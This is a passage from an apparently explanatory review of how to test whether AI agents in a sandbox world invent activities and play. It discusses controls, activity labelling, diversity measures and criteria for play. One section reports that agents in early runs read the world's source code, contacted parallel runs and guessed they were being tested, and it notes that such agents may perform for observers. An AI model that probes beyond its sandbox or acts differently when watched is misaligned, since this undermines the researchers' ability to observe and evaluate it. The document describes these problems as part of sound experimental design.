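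Five runs are enough to show that agents can produce a wide range of activities without the persona, but too few to rule out that the persona has a sizeable effect on how often a particular activity appears. For example, eight of the thirteen main agents climbed the Spire. If only 20% of agents would do so without the persona, a group of five would still include at least one climber about two times in three, and one in five is not statistically distinguishable from eight in thirteen (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.29). The finding of no clear difference also depends on which activities the agents recorded in their notes, although Cloos and colleagues also publish activity timelines for the five runs. The persona could have changed how long the agents persisted with an activity, or how enthusiastically they wrote about it, without changing which activities they listed.

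### Other models with the same prompts

The researchers also gave the full set-up, persona included, to five agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the Codex coding assistant and five running Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 in Kimi Code. Both groups took up far fewer kinds of activity. Only one Codex agent recorded building a tower, none of the Kimi agents recorded laying a pattern on the ground, and only one of the ten reported reaching the Spire. The Codex agents spent more of their time resting or tidying their files than the Claude agents did.

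The ten agents read the same persona, memory headings and object names, and received the same request to continue, yet most of them did little. So the prompt text alone is not enough to produce the variety seen with Opus 4.7. It could still be necessary, or Opus could respond more strongly to hints.

The experimenters changed the model and the coding assistant together, so we can't conclude that GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 are less inventive models. Each assistant has its own default instructions and tools, and one that encourages its model to finish quickly and report back could make any model look idle. To separate the two effects, a tester would put different models into the same assistant. Cloos and colleagues did this with two other Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, with thirteen agents each, although those runs lasted only ten hours. The three Claude models also received different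 scores for play, but they all come from one developer, so the results don't show how other companies' models would do in Claude Code.

### Keeping the agent inside the trial

In early runs, the agents had access to the surrounding computer. Some read the source code that defines the world. Others found parallel runs and interacted with them. Some inferred from the directory names and layout that they were in an experiment, and wrote notes about what the researchers might be testing.

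An agent that has read the source code can use the hidden mechanic without having discovered it. If two agents have been in contact, their shared activities no longer count as independent inventions. An agent that believes someone is studying it may produce what it thinks the audience wants to see, just as a child plays differently when a parent is filming.

The researchers responded by running each agent in a separate software container, with its own view of the file system and no network connection except to the island. The agents can no longer reach the source code or the other runs. They may still be suspicious, because the prompt mentions an automated system that sends messages and the command file describes a chat function for players. One agent announced in the chat that it had finished a monument, although it was alone on the island. A tester should search the transcripts for remarks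 about being tested or watched, and report how many agents made them.

### Asking the agent to invent tasks

A tester could also openly ask the agent to come up with something to do. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) did this in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* with Qwen3-4B, a small language model. Their agent worked in a folder of files, where it could read, write and run code. At the start of each run, the harness prompted it to generate a task, taking into account its notes from earlier runs. The system prompt also encouraged it to be curious.

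The agent solved its own tasks well but chose unadventurous ones, such as a calculator, a password generator, checkers for leap years and prime numbers, and a Celsius-to-Fahrenheit converter. Nachkov and colleagues point out that these are common exercises in the model's training data. The agent looked around its folder only if the prompt encouraged it to, and then often got stuck rereading the same files. When it forgot to record a finished task, it proposed the same one again in the next run.

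Cloos and colleagues present their experiment as a contrast because their agents made up activities without being told to generate tasks. The designs do differ in this way, but the comparison doesn't show that leaving out the instruction makes agents more inventive. Opus 4.7 is also far more capable than Qwen3-4B, and an island with a rock and a ring offers more possibilities than a folder of Python files. To learn what the instruction does, a tester would have to give it to some of the agents on the island and not to the others.

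Developers sometimes use a sandbox to generate training tasks. In *AgentEvolver*, Zhai, Tao and colleagues (2025) have a language model explore a sandbox, and the system turns the recorded paths into practice tasks that suit a user's preferences. They give the model a list of the objects in the world and what it can do with each, so that it doesn't wander aimlessly. This makes sense for training, but it would spoil a test of self-set goals, because aimless wandering is one of the things the tester needs to know about.

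### Agents left alone without a world

The island is unusual because it gives the agent a body. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave agents only a memory store and a way to message a human operator. He ran six models three times each, with ten cycles per run. The agent's closing note from each cycle became its starting point for the next. In the prompt, he told the agents that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. He also described them as designed for "continuous exploration" and told them that they must choose what to explore.

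The 18 runs fell into three groups. In seven, the agent set itself a project and worked through it. In one of these, OpenAI's o3 designed a variant of an ant-colony algorithm and wrote a program to test it, although it could not run code. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself, for instance by predicting its own next action. In the other seven, it philosophised about its own nature. Every time, GPT-5 and o3 chose projects and Claude Opus 4.1 chose philosophy. Grok 4 did something different in each of its three runs.

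The agents had no objects to handle, so it is not surprising that so many turned their attention to themselves. Szeider attributes the patterns to training data rather than self-awareness, and the design allows for other influences too. The operator replied when an agent wrote, and some replies changed the course of a run. One Opus agent concluded that its time was finite after the operator mentioned being mortal. Szeider also set the models' temperature, which controls how random their word choice is, at or close to zero. Three runs of the same model would then tend to resemble each other even if the model had no strong preference, so the consistency is weaker evidence of a preference than it seems.

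GPT-5 reliably gave itself projects when it could only write, whereas its successor, GPT-5.5, did little on the island, where it had a body and some blocks. Although the models and harnesses differed, the results suggest that passivity in one sandbox is not enough to call a model passive.

The AI Village is a messier and much longer-running case. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes it as an experiment in which agents have their own virtual computers, memory files and a group chat. The AI Village team usually sets a new goal every Monday, but it has occasionally let the agents choose. Its published accounts of those weeks are summaries written by a language model, with a warning that they may contain errors.

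The agents' previous activities strongly influenced what they did with their free time. In July 2025, just after a competition to sell merchandise, the organisers told them to do whatever they liked, and they spent much of the break trying to fix the sizes of their T-shirts (AI Digest, *Holiday*, 2025). They also played a role-playing game about a heist, but a viewer had suggested it, so it was not an example of invented play. AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to* describes another free week, in which one agent played the puzzle game 2048, another tried Sudoku, and a third wrote a newsletter. The group also spent a lot of effort documenting supposed software bugs that were probably its own mistakes.

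The organisers later tried to prevent this kind of carry-over. In December 2025, according to AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025), they asked the agents to pick something entirely new, but also suggested clearing their inboxes as a side-quest, and two agents built elaborate systems to do it. In February 2026 they urged the agents not "to sleep, wait, or monitor", an instruction much like the automatic reply on the island. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) lists results including dashboards, a handbook, a timeline of the Village's history and a series of at least 52 essays by a single agent.

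Much of this resembles office work, and the agents had office equipment. They also had months of notes about earlier assignments, other agents to copy, and sometimes an audience. The Village shows that current agents will readily find something to do on a networked computer, but not where their ideas came from. A sandbox trial should therefore begin with empty memory files and one agent per world.

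### Controls

To find out what produced the activities, a tester has to change one thing at a time. The control that takes the least compute is a random policy, which picks commands and targets by chance and needs no language model. It shows how many heaps and apparent patterns the physics produces on its own. A random policy produces no text, so the tester can compare it with the agents only on movements and objects.

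While some runs use less text than the ordinary prompt, others can explicitly ask agents to invent tasks. If agents do much more when asked, they have the ability to invent tasks but not the inclination to do so unasked. If they do about the same, either the ordinary prompt already works as a request or the agents don't need one. The runs with less text can help distinguish between these explanations. Repeating the trial in a second world shows whether the agents respond to their surroundings or reuse the same few ideas.

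| Control | What the tester changes | What the result can show | In the island experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | A program picks commands and targets by chance | How much apparent structure arises by accident | Not among the comparison groups |
| No persona | The persona file goes first, then the memory headings, the automatic reply and the object names, one at a time | Whether that piece of text supplied the activity | Five agents without the persona and with a reduced prompt; the other text stayed |
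| Another model | The model, with the same assistant, prompts and number of actions | Whether the range of activities depends on the model | Five agents each for GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, in different assistants; thirteen each for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, in the same assistant for ten hours |
| Another world | The objects, their number and the hidden mechanic | Whether the activities depend on the surroundings | Not among the comparison groups |
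| Explicit request to invent tasks | One added instruction | Whether the agent can do more than it does unasked | Not among the comparison groups; Nachkov and colleagues used such a request with a smaller model and a folder of files |

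## Recording and counting the activities an agent invents

After a free period, the tester has many hours of records but no score. To count the activities the agent invented, the tester has to divide the records into stretches and decide which stretches show the same activity. Biologists do this for animals with an ethogram, a fixed list of defined behaviours. The same method works for agents, although the choice of list affects the count.

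### Labelling the record

Cloos and colleagues kept three records of each agent on their island: the state of the world at every simulation step, the transcript of each session, and the agent's memory files. They could replay any moment from the first record. The transcript included the agent's reasoning in English, which observers of animals never get. The researchers watched replays, noted which activities recurred, and turned these into a fixed list of 25 labels.

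| Category | Labels |
|---|---|
| Building | Tower, tall tower (at least ten blocks), stairs, pyramid, structure, other |
| Ground pattern | Drawing, mandala, constellation, spiral, letter, other |
| Sport | Basketball, bowling, ring tossing, juggling, other |
| Climbing | Ascent of the Spire, ascent of the Peak, other |
| Experiment | Four techniques, such as jumping before a throw, and other |

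An LLM judge, a language model that labels or scores records, then read the transcript of every session. The judge was Claude Opus 4.7, the model that also ran the thirteen main agents. It divided each hour into back-to-back spans and gave each span one of the 25 labels or marked it as file-keeping, rest or a service failure. Its instructions were to go by what the agent did rather than its larger aim, to prefer the most specific label, and to write a one-sentence summary with evidence for each span.

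Every span had to last at least five minutes, and the judge merged anything shorter into its neighbour. If an agent tossed the ring for four minutes between building two towers, the timeline would show only tower-building. The minimum stops a stray throw from counting as an activity, but it also hides short activities, even though an agent that acts quickly can do a lot in four minutes. The judge also ignored the last five minutes of the hour, after the warning about the reset, so it could find at most eleven activities in a session.

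The researchers made a second count from the memory files. The same model read what each agent had written by the end of its run and marked which of 20 activities the agent had recorded. In this count, the model could also add a new name for any activity that didn't fit the list. The memory count misses activities the agent didn't write down, and it doesn't measure how long an activity lasted. The two counts also treat overlapping labels differently. A tall tower gets two marks in the memory count, because under the prompt's rules it also counts as a tower, but only one label in the timeline.

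### What the thirteen agents did

The thirteen timelines differ a lot. In four, the agent built a column of at least ten blocks. In eight, the agent climbed the Spire, and the first ascent came as early as the second hour and as late as the thirtieth. In nearly all of them, the agent discovered the hidden mechanic with the rock.

Agents 11 and 12 spent noticeable time doing nothing, as did Agent 9 after it built a spiral galaxy out of blocks. Agent 9 wrote that it was resting on the edge of its galaxy, then answered the next few automatic messages with a full stop. The judge's category for this is "resting", which under the prompt applies only to deliberate pauses. Agent 9's statement that it was resting is the only evidence in the transcript that its pause was deliberate.

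Agent 12, which kept choosing figures it hadn't yet drawn, had the narrowest repertoire. It laid out one figure per hour from the second hour to the last, including a compass, a butterfly and a sailboat. It never stepped onto a raised platform. It had wrongly written in its notes that jumping was useless for climbing, so its focus on drawing came at least partly from that mistake.

Cloos and colleagues compare models by plotting the number of different labels an agent has received so far against its hours on the island. The curves for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 stop at ten hours, so a fair comparison with Opus 4.7 has to use its count at ten hours. The researchers also warn that their fixed list of labels limits how much diversity the curves can show.

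### How a fixed list caps the count

Agent 12's activity count depends heavily on the list. Its 29 figures count as one activity by category, at most six by label, or 29 if each figure counts separately. The sailboat and the anchor are different pictures, but the agent made both by carrying cubes to chosen coordinates. Calling any of these counts the true number would be arbitrary, so a tester should choose the level of detail before the trial and preferably report the count at two levels.

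*Bridging Values and Behavior* addresses a related problem in scoring a household agent with no external task. Its evaluator gives less and less credit for similar actions, judging similarity by the action, the objects and the effect. Wiping a clean table again gets little credit, while wiping a second table counts as new. The rule works well for housework, but the difficulty would remain for agent 12 because the evaluator would still have to decide whether a sailboat and an anchor are different effects.

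The list also limits how many activities the tester can count. If an agent invents a different activity every hour for thirty hours, a list of 25 labels can't give it a count of thirty. The count will flatten much earlier, because many of the new activities will fall under one of the five "other" labels. An agent that ran out of ideas after fifteen hours could produce the same curve. The tester can distinguish the two by tracking how much time falls under "other". If that share keeps rising, the agent is still inventing activities that the list has no specific labels for. Since the judge wrote a summary of every span, the tester can then read the summaries, add labels, and relabel every agent's spans with the longer list.

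A list drawn from one model's runs will also fit that model best. If the list came from Claude's runs and GPT-5.5 had a habit that no Claude agent shared, the list would leave it out, and a comparison of the two models would understate the range of GPT-5.5's activities.

### Checking the judge against people

Cloos and colleagues do not report comparing the judge's activity labels with labels made by people. Some labels do agree with independent evidence, such as the recorded positions showing that the eight agents credited with climbing the Spire had stood on it. Other labels are harder to verify this way. The judge reads the agent's commentary along with its actions, so it may accept the word "basketball" from an agent that only threw one cube toward the ring.

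A tester can check the judge by cutting the recordings into five-minute windows and drawing a random sample. Two people watch the replays and label each window independently, without seeing the judge's labels. The tester then computes Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of windows on which two labellers agree, and p_e is the share expected if each had assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Suppose the judge and a person each call 70% of the windows "ground pattern" and the rest "something else", and they agree on 80%. Chance would give 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, so κ = 0.22/0.42, or about 0.52, which is much weaker agreement than the 80% suggests. The agreement between the two people shows how closely a judge could reasonably be expected to agree with a person.

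A count of distinct activities can be wrong even when kappa is high, because a single wrong label can add an activity that never happened. If a judge labels 150 spans for one agent and gets 3% wrong, four or five mistaken labels could each raise the total by one, out of a maximum of 25. People should therefore check the first appearance of every label for every agent. With thirteen agents and 25 labels, that is at most 325 short clips. Rerunning the judge on transcripts without the agent's commentary would also help, by showing how many labels depend on what the agent called its own behaviour.

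### Writing an activity as a program

A short program can assign some labels without a judge. For example, it can find a tall tower by searching the recorded positions for ten blocks in one column. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to whole games by representing a goal as a program that scores a record of behaviour.

Each program has a section that describes the play and another that sets the scoring. It may also have a section for preparing the room and one for ending the game. Agent 9's bowling, which it took up in its eleventh hour, would look roughly like this in a simplified version of their language:

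```
(setup       (ten pins stand in a triangle))
(preference  knocked-down ?pin
   (then (once (and (agent_holds Rock) (agent_behind foul_line)))
         (hold (and (not (agent_holds Rock)) (in_motion Rock)))
         (once (displaced ?pin 0.5))))
(terminal    (two throws made))
(scoring     (count knocked-down))
```

"Then" means the stages must occur in this order. "Once" requires a condition to be true at some moment, and "hold" requires it to stay true for a period. An interpreter goes through the record step by step. It waits until the agent is holding the rock behind the foul line, then until the rock is moving freely, and then checks which pins have moved at least half a metre. If the throw displaces seven pins, the agent scores 7. The agent scores nothing for carrying a pin away by hand, because no throw came first. Cubes the rock creates on impact don't count either, since they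 weren't among the ten pins.

Once the activity is a program, the tester can run it on every other agent's record to find bowling under any name, and can check whether the agent followed its own rules. But the program may include rules the agent never wrote. Agent 9's scripts contain the triangle of ten pins and the foul line, but the translator added the two throws, the half-metre threshold and the scoring to complete the program. The agent had introduced its bowling as a physics test of chain reactions, so the program may present as a game something closer to an experiment. To measure the translator's influence, two people could each write a program for the same activity and compare the scores the programs give to the same recordings.

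### Ninety-eight games invented by people

Davidson and colleagues collected their games from people recruited online. Each participant explored a simulated child's bedroom with balls, blocks and other objects, then described a single-player game with a scoring system, which they could try and revise. Sessions took 44 minutes on average. After excluding duplicates, unclear descriptions and games that broke the rules, the researchers translated 98 games into programs by hand.

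They then counted the structures that make up these programs, ignoring which object each one mentioned. One structure, for example, describes an object moving while the agent isn't holding it, which covers throwing and rolling. They found 126 different structures. The five most common made up 47.5% of all occurrences, while 63, or half, appeared only once. People had reused a few simple structures heavily and added many rare ones. People also shared some common sense about objects. Many threw balls and stacked blocks, a few threw blocks, and nobody stacked balls.

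The rare structures account for about 12% of all occurrences. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard method for predicting unseen types, therefore implies that about one in eight further occurrences would be a structure that nobody in the sample had used. The estimate assumes independent draws, which structures in the same game are not, but it suggests that people would invent many structures in that room that did not appear in the 98 games.

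A tester could use a collection like this as a human baseline, but these 98 games wouldn't suit the agents on the island, because the bedroom has different objects and the participants were asked for a game with a score, while the agents were not. For a fair baseline, people would have to spend time in the same sandbox under the same instructions. The tester should also compare equal numbers of activities, because a larger sample will contain more distinct structures even if whoever invented them is no more inventive.

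### What happened when a program invented the games

Davidson and colleagues also built a generator of new games. It starts with a fitness function, f(g) = θ · φ(g). φ(g) is a list of 89 features of game g, such as the size of its program and whether its parts refer to one another, and θ is a list of learned weights. To learn the weights, the researchers made 1,024 damaged copies of each human game, each time replacing a random piece of its program with a randomly generated one. They then adjusted the weights so that the originals scored higher than the damaged copies.

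A search algorithm called MAP-Elites then looked for games with high fitness. It keeps a grid of 2,000 cells, each for a different combination of properties, such as how many ball-throwing or block-stacking elements a game contains. The algorithm picks a game from the grid, changes part of it, and finds the cell where the result belongs. The new game stays if the cell is empty or if its fitness is higher than that of the game already there. The 98 human games would fill only 47 of the cells. Half of the 2,000 generated games had higher fitness than the median human game.

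The researchers then asked 100 other people to rate games on seven five-point scales, including fun, creativity and how human-like the game seemed. The games were 30 made by people, 30 generated ones from the same cells, and 30 generated ones from cells with no human example. Raters saw descriptions that GPT-4 had written from the programs, so the "fun to play" ratings measure how fun a game sounded.

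The generated games from human-occupied cells did not differ significantly from the human games on any scale. Raters found the games from empty cells less human-like, less fun to play and harder to understand than the human games, even though the researchers had dropped the ten with the lowest fitness from the comparison. Some of the empty-cell games combined sensible parts that didn't belong together, such as throwing golf balls and placing blocks. Raters didn't agree with each other much, so the lack of a significant difference in the first comparison doesn't prove that the games were equally good. The differences for the empty cells are still large enough to be convincing.

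The empty cells are more instructive for counting inventions. If a tester rewarded agents for doing what no person had done, incoherent combinations would score well. The fitness function has the opposite weakness. Games with higher fitness sounded more fun and more human-like to the raters but less creative, apparently because the most typical games scored highest. A measure of invention should credit unfamiliar activities without giving equal credit to nonsense.

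### Novelty that an observer can learn from

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) define a system as open-ended for a given observer if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable. The observer uses the first t products to predict a later one, number T. The error of that prediction is ℓ(t, T), and E[ℓ(t, T)] is the average error over chance variation.

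Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

In words, an observer who stops learning will always meet something harder to predict further on, while an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting any given product. Suppose a tester asks someone to predict what an agent will do in three later sessions, after reading the transcripts of the first 5, 9 or 19. These made-up errors would fit the definition as far as they go:

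| Sessions read | Error for session 10 | Error for session 20 | Error for session 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| 9 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 19 | – | 1.2 | 2.2 |

The errors rise along each row, which indicates novelty, and fall down each column, which indicates learnability.

Hughes and colleagues use a television to show why both novelty and learnability are necessary. If the screen shows random noise, the observer soon learns its statistics, and then no image is more surprising than any other. If someone keeps switching the set to an unrelated kind of noise, each switch is surprising, but past channels don't help the observer predict the next. Neither television is open-ended. The earlier definition by Sigaud and colleagues requires only that the process keep producing something new to the observer, and Hughes and colleagues added learnability to exclude cases like these.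 In a sandbox, learnability would exclude a random policy that leaves the blocks in a different heap every hour.

The result depends on what the observer is trying to predict. An observer who predicts only the category of agent 12's next activity will say "ground pattern" and be right almost every time, so the agent offers that observer no novelty. One who predicts the shape will often be wrong, but may improve after noticing that the agent avoids shapes it has already made and chose the sailboat to go with an earlier anchor. In the definition, the observer's measure of error reflects what the observer finds interesting, and Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix that measure in advance, without knowledge of the system. To follow that rule, a tester would draw up the ethogram from pilot runs and count activities only in new runs.

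No trial can verify a claim about everything an agent will ever produce, and a thirty-hour trial can support a claim about thirty hours at most. Hughes and colleagues therefore also define open-endedness up to a time horizon. They give the example of AdA, a DeepMind agent that learned an expanding range of tasks in a simulated world, though novelty began to level off after about a month of training.

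### Measuring diversity by scoring every activity against every other

*Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) compares behaviours by how well each one satisfies the goals of the others, which requires neither an ethogram nor an observer's predictions. The system keeps a population of pairs, each consisting of a reward program and a policy trained on it. One language model, the Planner, uses the population to suggest what kind of reward to try next, and another, the Mutator, writes the program. A pair survives if its policy scores higher on the pair's reward than random actions and every other policy in the population.

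The system runs every policy under every reward and enters the results in a cross-fitness matrix F, where F[i, j] is the average total reward of policy i under reward j. Since one program may give out thousands of points and another only a few, the researchers rescale each column so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1:

F̃[i, j] = (F[i, j] − min_k F[k, j]) / (max_k F[k, j] − min_k F[k, j])

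A policy's row in the rescaled matrix is its profile. This invented example has three policies in a world of blocks. The first was trained to build a tall column, the second to build a column that stays up, and the third to throw a rock far. Each cell gives the raw result, then the rescaled one.

| Policy | Tallest column (blocks) | Time a column stands (seconds) | Length of throw (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
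| Tall tower | 11 → 1 | 90 → 0.9 | 0 → 0 |
| Lasting tower | 10 → 0.9 | 100 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Rock throw | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 8 → 1 |

Bolouri and colleagues compute three numbers from such a matrix. One of them, Specialist Quality, is the average of the diagonal. It measures how well policies do on their own rewards compared with the rest of the population. In the example, every policy is the best at its own task, so the value is 1.

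Behavioral Diversity is the average distance between profiles over all pairs of policies. The distance between profiles a and b is 1 − (a · b)/(|a| |b|), which is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they have nothing in common. For the two tower-builders, a · b = 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 and |a| |b| = 1.81, so the distance is only about 0.006. Each of them is at distance 1 from the rock-thrower. The average is (0.006 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. It is below 1 because two of the three reward programs produce nearly the same behaviour.

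Grounded coverage counts the different profiles, after rounding to one decimal place, among policies that do well enough on their own rewards. A policy's result must exceed the average of random actions by more than half a standard deviation. The example gives 3 if all the policies meet this threshold. If the two values of 0.9 were 0.96, they would round to 1.0, the tower-builders would have the same profile, and the count would fall to 2.

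These measures can mislead when applied to an agent's inventions. Behavioral Diversity doesn't grow with the number of activities, so three unrelated activities and thirty would both score 1. If the agent in the example invented a third kind of tower, its score would actually fall, from 0.67 to about 0.5. The rescaling can also exaggerate small differences. Suppose a population has only two policies, and each scores 101 on its own reward and 100 on the other's. After rescaling, their profiles are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so two nearly identical behaviours get the highest possible diversity. A tester should therefore publish the raw matrix as well.

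### The diversity results in Habitats

Bolouri and colleagues tested their system in a card world with no built-in goal and in three simulated bodies: a cart with a pole, a one-legged hopper and a running cheetah. They compared it with two simpler versions. Direct Mutation has no Planner and passes each surviving reward straight to the Mutator. Independent Generation writes every new reward without reference to earlier ones. The values below describe the final population, averaged over the four environments with three runs in each.

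| Method | Specialist Quality | Behavioral Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Habitats | 0.853 | 0.383 |
| Direct Mutation | 0.822 | 0.218 |
| Independent Generation | 0.747 | 0.155 |

Habitats had the highest final diversity in all four environments. The results included a cheetah that galloped backwards and card games that combined spacing with prime numbers. In one card run, a policy trained on an arithmetic puzzle did better on several other rewards than the policies trained on those rewards. It replaced those policies, and the population became narrower until the Planner proposed new kinds of goal.

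Final diversity in the card world varied widely with the language model. It reached 0.80 with Gemini 4 Argon, 62% higher than with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 110% higher than with the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The lead over the simpler versions comes partly from the Planner, which receives the diversity score and is instructed to explore more when the score is low. The simpler versions get no such feedback. Each method also supplies its own rewards, so the profiles of two populations have different columns. Bolouri and colleagues acknowledge that the score describes the structure within a population and is not a common scale for comparing populations. They offer a separate test on goals unseen during evolution as the fairer comparison.

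As with SIMA 2's tasks, the backward gallop is a self-set goal only if "the agent" includes the model that proposed it, which here is the Planner. The prompts also supplied some ideas, such as arranging cards in patterns and matching values in the card world.

A tester could apply the same matrix to the island. The rows would be spans of recorded behaviour, and the columns would be programs for the activities the agents invented, like the one for bowling. If every agent's behaviour is scored against the same set of programs, the tester can make the comparison that Habitats couldn't make between its populations.

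### New to whom?

In its tenth hour, agent 9 laid the ring flat on a raised platform, climbed down and threw cubes at it from below. It called this basketball. Its model had been trained on text about basketball, so whether the activity counts as new depends on what it is compared with.

| New to | What the tester compares it with | Agent 9's basketball |
|---|---|---|
| The world | Everything people and other agents have done | Not new |
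| The agent's own history | The agent's records up to that point | New in the tenth hour |
| The model's training data | The text the model learned from | Not new as an idea |

It is easiest to establish that an activity is new to the agent itself, since the tester has all the transcripts. The memory files aren't enough, because an agent that forgets to record an activity may take it up again as if for the first time. Novelty to the agent also matters most for judging whether it keeps finding new things to do. Agent 12's figures were new to it hour after hour, although people have drawn hearts and anchors for centuries.

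The claim that an activity is new to the world is much stronger, and a failed search for earlier examples makes it more plausible but can't prove it. A human baseline in the same sandbox helps a little. If fifty people spend an afternoon on the island and none of them does what the agent did, the activity is at least not obvious.

Novelty relative to the training data is the hardest kind to check, because developers rarely publish that data. A tester can approximate it by asking a fresh copy of the agent's model, one with no experience of the sandbox, what someone could do with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. If bowling comes up in 90 of 100 answers, an agent that bowls is doing something its model already tended to suggest. The fresh copy serves as the observer in the definition by Hughes and colleagues. The tester can measure its surprise as −log₂ p, where p is the share of answers that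 contain the activity. This is about 0.15 bits for bowling and 6.6 bits for an activity that appears in one of 100 answers. The method can identify familiar ideas but can't confirm that an idea is original, because an activity that never appears in the answers may still have been in the training data.

An activity can also combine an old idea with a new method. Agent 9 tried to wear the ring, a familiar idea, but the simulator did not allow an object to be placed where the agent was standing. So the agent put the ring at the point where agents reappear after a fall, walked off the edge of the island, and came back inside the ring. Like the trick with the rock, this method can't have come from the model's training text. A tester should therefore judge the novelty of the goal and the method separately.

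All thirteen agents used the same model, so they shared the same training data. If ten of them bowl, even if they had no contact with each other, that is good evidence that the model readily comes up with bowling when given a rock and some blocks, but poor evidence that the agents invented bowling ten separate times.

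## Judging whether the agent plays and whether it enjoys it

A long list of activities does not show that an agent played, since a person can fill in a tax form, do the laundry and answer letters without playing. Biologists and philosophers have tried to distinguish play from other behaviour, and a tester can borrow their criteria. These criteria mostly concern what the player does, so the tester needs further tests to find out whether an agent enjoys an activity.

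### Criteria from animals and people

The biologist Gordon Burghardt set out five criteria in *The Genesis of Animal Play* (2005) for recognising play in species that observers can't question. A behaviour has to meet all five to count as play.

1. It does not fully serve its usual purpose in the situation where it occurs. A kitten that pounces on a leaf gets no meal.
2. The animal does it spontaneously, for its own sake or because it is rewarding in itself.
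3. It differs from the serious version in form or timing. It may be exaggerated, incomplete or aimed at the wrong target.
4. The animal repeats it, but not in a rigidly fixed form, which excludes the pacing of a caged bear.
5. The animal starts it when it is fed, healthy and free of stress.

These criteria can apply to animals very unlike us. In *Do Bumble Bees Play?*, Galpayage Dona and colleagues (2022) gave 45 bumblebees a clear path to food, with small balls in the areas beside the path. Individual bees rolled the balls between 1 and 117 times, although they gained nothing by it.

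Writers on human play emphasize rules more. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits described playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer who only wanted the ball in the hole would carry it there by hand. Golfers accept the less efficient method of hitting it with a club because that method makes the game possible.

The historian Johan Huizinga, in *Homo Ludens* (1938), described play as a voluntary activity that has its own rules, is limited in time and place, and brings no material profit. The sociologist Roger Caillois kept most of this in *Man, Play and Games* (1958) and added that the outcome must be uncertain. He also thought that games generally have either rules, as chess does, or make-believe, as when a child pretends to fly a plane.

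### The four signatures

Cloos and colleagues drew four signatures of play from this literature and looked for them in the records of their island agents.

| Signature | Main source | Example from agent 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-made rules and challenges | Huizinga, Caillois, Suits | It threw a block straight up, walked away, and had to return in time to catch it |
| Return with variation | Burghardt's fourth criterion | It came back to throwing and catching in several later sessions, with more objects |
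| Make-believe | Caillois; Burghardt on behaviour that isn't literal | A block landed on its head, so it treated the block as a hat and went for a walk in it |
| Goals held lightly | Burghardt's second criterion, Huizinga | It meant to put the ring on the Spire, found that it didn't fit, and settled for a lower platform |

The hat is a good example because the pretence affected what the agent did. It wrote a script for walking with the block on its head, timed how long the block stayed there, and tried to add another. Six hours later it deliberately balanced a tower of three blocks on its head. If the agent had only called the block a hat, the word would have been the only thing to observe.

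The signatures leave out some of Burghardt's criteria, and those are hard to apply on the island anyway. The agents don't eat and can't win, so hardly anything they do has a practical purpose, and the first criterion doesn't separate play from other behaviour. The fifth criterion has no obvious equivalent for a program. The nearest might be that the agent has no unfinished assignment and nobody is pressing it to act. The island agents met only the first half, because they had no assignment but received an automatic request to continue whenever they stopped.

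An LLM judge read each agent's transcripts and memory files and listed every episode that clearly showed at least one signature. Its instructions required physical action in the world and allowed it to list no episodes. The judge listed 682 episodes in 23 runs. The thirteen Opus 4.7 agents had 495 of these, an average of 38 each, while the GPT-5.5 agents averaged 15 and the Kimi K2.6 agents 22. Most episodes fell within one hour, but 162 lasted over several.

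The judge defined a self-made rule more broadly than Suits did, since it was instructed to also count a new goal the agent set itself. Agent 1's first attempts to climb the Spire qualified this way, although it tried every method it could think of and accepted no unnecessary restriction. Suits would call that mountaineering only if the agent had refused an easier way up. The throwing game fits his definition much better, because agent 1 could have caught the block without walking anywhere.

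### Scoring play from 0 to 100

In a separate analysis, Cloos and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to judge how strongly agents running on three Claude models showed the signatures. It read three runs at a time, one each from Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.7, in random order and without the models' names. The Haiku and Sonnet agents had only ten hours on the island, so the experimenters cut the Opus runs to the same length.

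The judge gave each episode a score from 0 to 100 on every signature. Written examples of human play fixed three points on each scale, and the judge had to place episodes between them. These are the examples for self-made rules, in shortened form:

| Score | Someone has a ball and a target, and is free to do anything with them |
|---|---|
| 0 | Moves the ball towards the target with no unnecessary rule |
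| 50 | Decides that the ball must bounce exactly three times before each attempt, and keeps to this |
| 100 | Sets a boundary and a throwing line, moves the ball only by bouncing it, starts again if it leaves the area, and needs five hits in a row to succeed |

Agent 1's throwing game shows how the scale works. In its sixth hour, the agent threw a block up and tried to catch it but missed every time. In the ninth hour it added the walk, first a round trip of 11 metres and, once that worked, one of 23 metres. The walk is one unnecessary restriction, consistently followed, so the game should score about 50 for self-made rules. The 50-point example for return with variation is a person who plays a melody, does something else, then plays it again at a different tempo. Agent 1 had also returned once by the tenth hour, so about 50 seems right there too. The complete run would deserve more, because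 the agent later juggled other objects and finally kept a block, the rock and the ring in the air at once. These scores are estimates from the published scales, since the catalogue of episodes gives only the signatures.

The experimenters then added up each agent's episode scores. The totals rose from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus, and Opus's total was about five times Haiku's on every signature.

### What the fivefold difference means

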